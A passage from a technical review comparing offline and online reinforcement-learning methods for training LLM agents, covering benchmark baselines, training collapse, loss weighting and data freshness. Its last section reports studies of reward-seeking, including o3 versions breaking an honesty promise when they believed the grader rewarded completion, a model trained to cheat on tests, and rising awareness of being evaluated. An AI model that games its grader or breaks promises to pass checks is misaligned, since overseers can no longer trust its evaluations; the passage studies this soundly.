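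The baselines also vary from paper to paper. With Qwen2.5 7B on WebShop, GRPO scores 66.1% in the results that Tan and colleagues use and 80.1% in those of Liu and colleagues, a difference larger than most of the gains reported for new methods. On ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, GiGPO originally scored 86.7%, but the GACA paper also quotes a later result of 93.3%, obtained with newer training software and a four-step history. GACA scored 92.2% after 150 updates and reached 96.9% only at update 275.

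A method's ranking can also change with the model. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B, GiGPO scored 70.0% on seen ALFWorld tasks, below GRPO's 73.6%. The search and tool-use results of Ren and colleagues cover other tasks and a larger model, but they do not include GiGPO, HCAPO or GACA.

### Collapse during training

Training an agent on its own attempts can also make it worse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 0.5-billion-parameter models on three small games: a choice between two gambles, a box-pushing puzzle and a walk across slippery ice. In the gambling and box-pushing games, agents trained with either PPO or GRPO improved at first, but then their performance collapsed. The agents' reasoning in the gambling game started out varied and ended as one repeated template, a failure the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

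PPO took longer to collapse than GRPO in these two games. GRPO was more stable in the ice game, probably because random slips made it hard for PPO's critic to predict the value of a state. A 3B model trained on WebShop did not collapse with either method.

The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task gave an early warning of collapse. On the Frozen Lake task, PPO's spread dropped sharply at update 40, and its average reward collapsed at update 90. A small spread is a particular problem for GRPO because minor differences in form can then drive the updates. For example, RAGEN's training subtracts 0.1 for a badly formatted response. If three attempts score 1 and a fourth scores 0.9, GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 each and the fourth −1.73, the same values as if the fourth had failed completely.

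One way to counter training collapse is to train only on the tasks whose attempts vary most in reward. In FrozenLake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed PPO's collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it. The filtering helped GRPO only modestly.

Rewarding only success also did little to improve the agents' reasoning. They often stopped reasoning before they acted, or described situations that did not match the game.

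### The influence of long attempts

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem in how training software adds up the updates. To keep each input short, many systems turn every step of an attempt into a separate training example. If the loss is then averaged over tokens, a longer attempt gets more weight. In one ALFWorld group, a success took 14 turns and a failure ran to the 50-turn limit. The failure supplied 79.5% of the pair's tokens and therefore got 79.5% of the weight.

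The same splitting can distort GRPO's average reward. If the software averages over training examples, the success counts 14 times and the failure 50 times, so the mean reward is 0.22 instead of 0.5. This raises the success's advantage to +1.89 and shrinks the failure's to −0.53.

The two distortions nearly cancel in this pair, which makes it risky to correct only one. In the table, "push" is an attempt's advantage multiplied by its share of the weight, calculated for the pair above. The last two columns give success rates on ALFWorld after training with each correction:

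| Correction | Push from success | Push from failure | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.39 | −0.42 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Average reward only | +0.21 | −0.79 | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Weights only | +0.94 | −0.26 | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | +0.50 | −0.50 | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Correcting only the average lets the long failure dominate, and both models did worse with it. The arithmetic does not explain why the full correction did better than no correction, since the pushes are nearly balanced in both cases. These success rates come from single training runs, but the full correction also did better in two further runs with the 3B model, with an average of 86.3% against 70.3%.

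The correction matters most when failures are much longer than successes. On WebShop, where their lengths are closer, it raised the success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% with the 1.5B model but lowered it from 64.8% to 57.0% with the 3B model.

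## Offline and online training compared

Online training takes a lot of computation because the agent must keep making new attempts, each with many model calls and often a simulated customer. Its advantage is that the data always come from situations the current agent gets into. Whether this justifies the computation depends on how often the agent's mistakes lead it into situations that the stored data don't cover, and on how much of the same benefit can come from refreshing those data occasionally.

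### The argument for fresh data

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Even a well-trained agent makes occasional mistakes.
2. A mistake leads to states that the stored data do not contain.
3. A loss on stored pairs does not control what the agent does in those states.
4. New attempts by the current agent contain those states, and their rewards show which responses work.

The first premise matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 2% chance of error at each step, 92% of 4-step runs are free of errors, but only 36% of 50-step runs are.

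The second premise is trivially true, because almost every full history is unique, but its importance depends on whether the network treats the new state like one from its training data. It probably does when a refund agent has looked up an order twice, but it may not when the agent has opened another customer's order.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of stored actions in stored states, so two agents that behave identically in those states have the same loss, however they behave elsewhere. For example, if the data contains no case of opening the wrong customer's order, the loss can't distinguish an agent that notices the name and goes back from one that refunds the wrong customer. The objective behind DPO penalises departures from the reference policy in every state the agent visits, but minimising the loss can enforce this only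 in states that appear in the data.

How much harm this does depends on how well good behaviour carries over to new states. Real agents fall between two extremes. If the agent keeps its 2% error rate everywhere, a 50-step run contains one wrong step on average. The average rises to about 19 if every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

The fourth premise holds only if the agent sometimes recovers by chance. If it recovers from a certain mistake 5% of the time, it has a 34% chance of recovering at least once in eight attempts where it makes that mistake. An agent that never recovers can learn from its rewards to avoid the mistake, but not to repair it.

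The argument therefore favours training on the agent's own states, which does not require training online throughout. A stored dataset can include the agent's failed attempts and tested corrections to them, as in Critical Step Optimization (CSO). But training changes which mistakes the agent makes, so the stored attempts may not cover its later mistakes.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, casts doubt on whether the argument applies to ordinary text generation. A language model writing a summary cannot delete a poorly chosen word, so it has little opportunity to learn recovery. Agents are often in a better position because they can return to an earlier page or repeat a failed search, though they usually cannot take back a payment.

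### Is judging easier than acting?

The same paper explains the advantage of online training differently. It starts from the observation that, for chatbots, the older two-stage method usually works better than DPO, which skips that method's separate reward model. This is puzzling because the reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data it was trained on, and the new replies it scores add none.

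The two methods give the same result in an idealised case. Any policy defines a reward for a reply, which is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the reply's tokens. Suppose the available reward models are exactly those that the available policies define in this way, and that training finds the exact optimum. The reward model that best fits the preferences then corresponds to the policy that best fits them, so fitting a reward model first does not change the resulting policy. The paper proves a similar result for DPO with a reference policy, if the available policies include the ideal ones.

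The proposed reason for the difference in practice is that judging is often simpler than acting, and neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. A model judging a refund mainly has to check that the refunded item matches the complaint, while a model making the refund must also find the order, read it and use the shop's software correctly. Many policies would fit a limited set of refund pairs, including some that memorise actions for particular orders. Far fewer would do best according to a simple judge, so learning the judge first narrows the search for a policy.

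The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the DPO loss with the same settings. The offline version trained on stored human preferences. The online version fitted a reward model to those preferences, sampled 25 new summaries per post, and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three seeds:

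| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO starting from the SFT model scored about 6 points higher than one pass of offline DPO with the same number of gradient steps. Each run's starting model generated the new summaries, so the training resembles one round of semi-online training more than the continuous sampling in GRPO.

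Two findings support the idea that summaries are easier to judge than to write. When the researchers sampled several summaries and kept the one with the highest reward, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose almost as well as one the same size. A reward model much larger than the policy brought no clear improvement.

Two further experiments were designed to remove the gap between judging and acting. The first used two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, and online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the reward measured overlap with a hidden reference summary. Judging perfectly would require the reference itself, which a model could then copy. Online training did not improve the overlap score, which was 0.352 against 0.354 for offline DPO.

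The results of these tests also fit other explanations. Two-word summaries leave almost no room for errors to compound. In the overlap test, the reward model had to predict similarity to a text it never saw, so it may have labelled the new summaries poorly. The paper tested five rival explanations, including better regularisation and easier optimisation. It found evidence against each as a full explanation but does not claim to have ruled them out.

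The paper predicts a larger advantage for online training in agent tasks, where acting requires more planning, but does not test this. The original puzzle also changes for agents, because a new attempt can produce information that a reward model fitted to old preferences could not supply. For example, when a refund agent makes a new attempt, the shop's database can show whether the right refund went through.

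### How fresh do the data need to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) directly varied how up to date the training data was. They trained Llama-3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on responses generated by a copy of the model. In offline training, they never updated this copy. In online training, they synchronised it with the model being trained after every step, and in semi-online training, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained the model with online GRPO.

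For mathematics problems, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair combined the best with the worst. The first three columns show accuracy on mathematics tests. The last two show chat scores with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
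|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | – | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

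(Two column headings in the paper's main chat table appear to be swapped. The AlpacaEval figures here follow a later table in the same paper.)

On Math500, offline DPO gained about 6 points over the starting model, and refreshing the data added another 3.5 to 5 points. How often the generator was updated made no clear difference in mathematics, given standard errors above 1 point on Math500 and at least 4 points on AMC23. Refreshing mattered more in chat, where all the refreshed versions scored about 20 points above offline DPO on AlpacaEval. Updating the generator every 100 steps was too unstable to use in chat, because 32 steps already covered the whole set of prompts.

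The mathematics result also suggests that online training does better only partly, if at all, because judging is easier than acting. The offline and online versions used the same answer checker, so neither had to learn a reward model, but fresh data still helped.

Some runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, so freshness was not always the only difference. In online mathematics training, keeping the reference fixed increased the risk that responses would become very short and accuracy would fall. Updating the reference also helped in earlier mathematics experiments by Xiong, Shi and colleagues.

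DPO performed about as well as GRPO despite having a weaker theoretical link to expected reward. GRPO updates the policy using an estimate of the gradient of expected reward. DPO instead fits the relation between two responses, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that no theorem establishes how much lowering the DPO loss raises expected reward. DPO used only two responses per prompt, and adding the other correct and incorrect responses made no substantial difference.

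Adding an SFT loss did not help Lanchantin and colleagues either, because the probabilities of the chosen responses did not fall much. Removing the SFT loss from Agentic-DPO and IPR, however, was very harmful. The results possibly differ because Lanchantin and colleagues took both responses from the model being trained, which could already produce the required format, whereas the agent methods usually have to raise the probability of an expert's action.

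All these tasks are single-turn, so any conclusion about agents is an inference. It seems fairly safe to infer that some refreshing helps, because an agent has more ways than a model answering one question to reach situations its data doesn't cover. It is less clear that refreshing every 100 updates would be often enough, because a small change in the policy can alter an early action and so change every state that follows. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for agents because the model could keep learning while slow attempts finish, but they report no agent results or time savings.

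### Direct comparisons on agent tasks

In 2024, Song and colleagues reported that ETO outperformed PPO. This result is now mainly of historical interest because later PPO agents have scored higher on ALFWorld than ETO did, though with newer base models.

Chen and Yuille provide a more recent comparison, training the same Qwen3.5 models with Agentic-DPO and online GRPO. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three seeds:

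| Model | Method | StableToolBench, original | StableToolBench, altered | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | GRPO | 85.0 ± 2.9 | 79.8 ± 4.2 | 32.1 ± 1.9 |
| 2B | Agentic-DPO | 90.9 ± 1.3 | 85.5 ± 1.5 | 35.2 ± 1.6 |
| 4B | GRPO | 86.4 ± 2.3 | 82.1 ± 5.3 | 35.4 ± 1.8 |
| 4B | Agentic-DPO | 91.3 ± 1.0 | 89.4 ± 1.2 | 38.5 ± 1.4 |
| 9B | GRPO | 88.6 ± 1.1 | 84.9 ± 3.0 | 40.0 ± 2.5 |
| 9B | Agentic-DPO | 94.1 ± 0.1 | 92.0 ± 0.1 | 41.4 ± 3.5 |

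On τ-bench with the 9B model, the two methods are effectively tied, with a difference of 1.4 points and a standard error of about 2.5. Agentic-DPO leads by 3.1 points with the smaller models. That is a little over two standard errors, which is only suggestive with three seeds.

Agentic-DPO beats GRPO on StableToolBench, but this may be due to the varied tool formats it uses rather than the difference between offline and online training. With the 9B model, SFT with those formats also beat GRPO, and Chen and Yuille do not mention using them for GRPO. The formats helped SFT much less on τ-bench, so they matter less to the comparison there.

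The small group size of four attempts may also have hurt GRPO's performance. Chen and Yuille observe that all four attempts often received the same score on StableToolBench, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. At a success rate of 85%, this happens in 52% of groups of four but only 27% of groups of eight.

On τ-bench with the 9B model, a GRPO training step took 8.5 times as long as an Agentic-DPO step (13.6 and 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, respectively), because GRPO required new multi-turn attempts. Total training time also depends on the number of steps, which Chen and Yuille do not give for GRPO. If GRPO needed only an eighth as many steps, the totals would be close. They attribute Agentic-DPO's factor of 1.6 to processing two actions per step, so it may not include the time spent sampling the agent's proposals.

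The result is still encouraging for developers who have good expert trajectories. However, a stronger GRPO setup might have scored higher, so the result does not establish that offline training is as good as online training in general.

Few other studies have trained the same agent both offline and online. The 2025 workshop study of a gridworld and a racing game did, but results from control tasks are weak evidence about which method would produce a better customer-service agent.

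### What a fair comparison would match

Five things should be the same in both versions, or at least reported for both: the starting model, the expert data, the number of environment steps, the effort spent on tuning, and access to rewards. Chen and Yuille's comparison on τ-bench meets some of these conditions:

| Condition | Agentic-DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.5 | The same |
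| Expert data | Released retail trajectories, with varied formats | The same trajectories; no mention of varied formats |
| Environment steps | None during training | New attempts for every update; total not given |
| Tuning | One set of settings for all models and benchmarks | Groups of four; little else given |
| Feedback | The expert's action at each step | Rewards for the agent's own attempts |

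A researcher who tunes only one of the methods being compared could easily find that it performs better. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly until they changed the optimiser's epsilon setting. In their GRPO runs, increasing the number of responses per prompt beyond eight did not help.

The number of environment steps is harder to match, because avoiding them is much of the appeal of offline training. Developers with stored logs and no simulator need to know how good an agent they can train from those logs, while developers with a simulator need to know which method performs best within a given budget. Scores at several total costs would help both groups, if the totals include collecting the expert data and building the preference pairs.

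Researchers could isolate the effect of fresh data by repeating Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment with an agent. One version would train on 20,000 attempts by the starting agent. The other would use the same loss and the same number of attempts, but collect them in 100 batches of 200, each from the latest agent. If the second version did better and the gap grew with the horizon, that would be good evidence for the compounding-errors argument. If the gap stayed the same at every horizon, another explanation would be more likely.

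### Between offline and online

Several methods refresh part of the data. They differ in whether the new material includes the states in which the agent acts, or only its actions in old states:

| Method | States in the training data | Agent's actions in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO on whole attempts | Fixed | Fixed |
| Agentic-DPO | Fixed expert states | Refreshed each round |
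| PivotRL | Taken from stored trajectories | Sampled from the current agent |
| ETO, repeated rounds | Expert's fixed, agent's refreshed each round | Refreshed each round |
| GRPO | Current agent's | Current agent's |

Repeated training rounds have given mixed results for agents. ETO improved for two rounds on WebShop and ScienceWorld and then declined, while CSO kept its gains through a third. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online training worked well even though it went through the same 1,000 prompts more than 40 times, so repeating tasks does not by itself explain ETO's decline. ETO's fixed expert trajectories may matter more, since Lanchantin and colleagues generated new responses for both sides of each pair. They also chose the best checkpoint on separate test prompts.

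*PivotRL* (2026) uses online reinforcement learning on parts of stored trajectories. It takes the trajectories a developer would use for SFT and samples new actions from the current agent at intermediate turns. It keeps only "pivots", turns where the outcomes of these actions vary widely. In the refund example, if the agent gets the lookup right 99% of the time, four samples have only a 4% chance of including both a success and a failure. If the agent picks the right item half the time, the chance is 88%. Training would therefore concentrate on the choice of item.

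PivotRL rewards actions that are functionally equivalent to the expert's, so the agent is not penalised for writing the same tool call differently. Like Agentic-DPO, however, it starts from states in stored trajectories, so it may miss situations that arise only from the agent's own earlier mistakes.

PivotRL raised accuracy by an average of 4.17% across four agent domains compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. On coding tasks, it was competitive with full online reinforcement learning while using a quarter as many rollout turns. NVIDIA used it to train Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, so the method works outside small academic experiments.

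*PivotRL* differed more from SFT on tasks unrelated to the agent training, where it scored 10.04% higher. The paper presents the loss of such abilities as a general weakness of SFT that online training avoids. Agentic-DPO may also preserve some of these abilities, even though it uses an SFT loss. Chen and Yuille trained a 9B model on one collection of tool-use data and tested it on BFCL-v3, a separate benchmark. On the part drawn from live use, SFT lowered the score from 56.1 to 51.5, while Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2. BFCL-v3 still tests tool use, so this is a narrower test of retained abilities than PivotRL's. It also did not include GRPO.

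### Do the two routes teach different aims?

Two agents with the same score may have learned to pursue different things. One might try to give the customer the right refund, while the other tries to satisfy whatever program checks the refund. They behave identically as long as the program rewards the right refund.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a program or another model. To measure this, they train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the copies then behave differently in the way the grader supposedly rewards, the beliefs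 must have caused the difference.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
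| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between them. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preferences changed little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

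Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on tests similarly raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Selection could explain such changes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average to how strongly the trait is correlated with success. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 actions per prompt, the researchers used GRPO to train a policy on a reward that did not depend on a particular trait. The trait still spread when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and declined when the correlation was negative.

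Repeatedly training an agent on its own successes can make a rare behaviour common. Suppose a refund agent reasons about the checking program in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If the agent is retrained each round to imitate its successful attempts and both success rates stay constant, the share of attempts that involve reasoning about the checking program rises to 1.2% after one round and 28% after 20.

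More varied training may strengthen this effect, because thinking about the grader can help in many environments, while a trick for one shop's software helps only with that software. *Physics of RL* finds this in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

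Offline training also involves selection. If attempts that consider the checking program succeed more often, they will appear more often on the chosen side of preference pairs. But the dataset is fixed, so examples of this habit do not become more common as the agent changes, and a developer can inspect the data before training. This suggests that offline training should produce less reward-seeking, although many passes over the same pairs could still strengthen the habit. The agent might also learn it from expert trajectories if they come from a model that already seeks reward.

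The evidence does not yet test this prediction, because Højmark and colleagues follow an online run with no matching agent trained offline. The closest to an offline measurement comes from Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same kind of test before and after online reinforcement learning and did not find the effect seen in o3. The "before" version was probably the one trained with DPO, since the developers' model page, *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, lists the stages as SFT, then DPO, then online reinforcement learning.

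If so, online training did not clearly increase reward-seeking in a model that had already had preference training. Measuring how DPO itself affected reward-seeking would require testing the SFT version as well. The finding is compatible with the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently and the effect may appear only in a longer or more varied training run.

A related trait, how often the model said that it might be taking a test, did change in opposite directions. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, DPO sharply reduced it, and online training from that point raised it again on every benchmark. The reason for the fall is unclear. A commenter on the study argues from a simplified model that DPO should make a trait more common whenever the chosen replies show it more often than the rejected ones. If the chosen replies in Olmo's data did show this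 trait more often, something else must have caused the fall, perhaps other features of the same replies. Awareness of being tested is also different from wanting to please the grader.

Existing methods allow a direct test. Researchers could train two copies of the same starting model on the same tasks, one offline and one online, stop both at similar success rates, and give each the contrasting documents. They would also need to test the starting model to tell whether any difference between the two agents arose because online training increased reward-seeking or because offline training reduced it.
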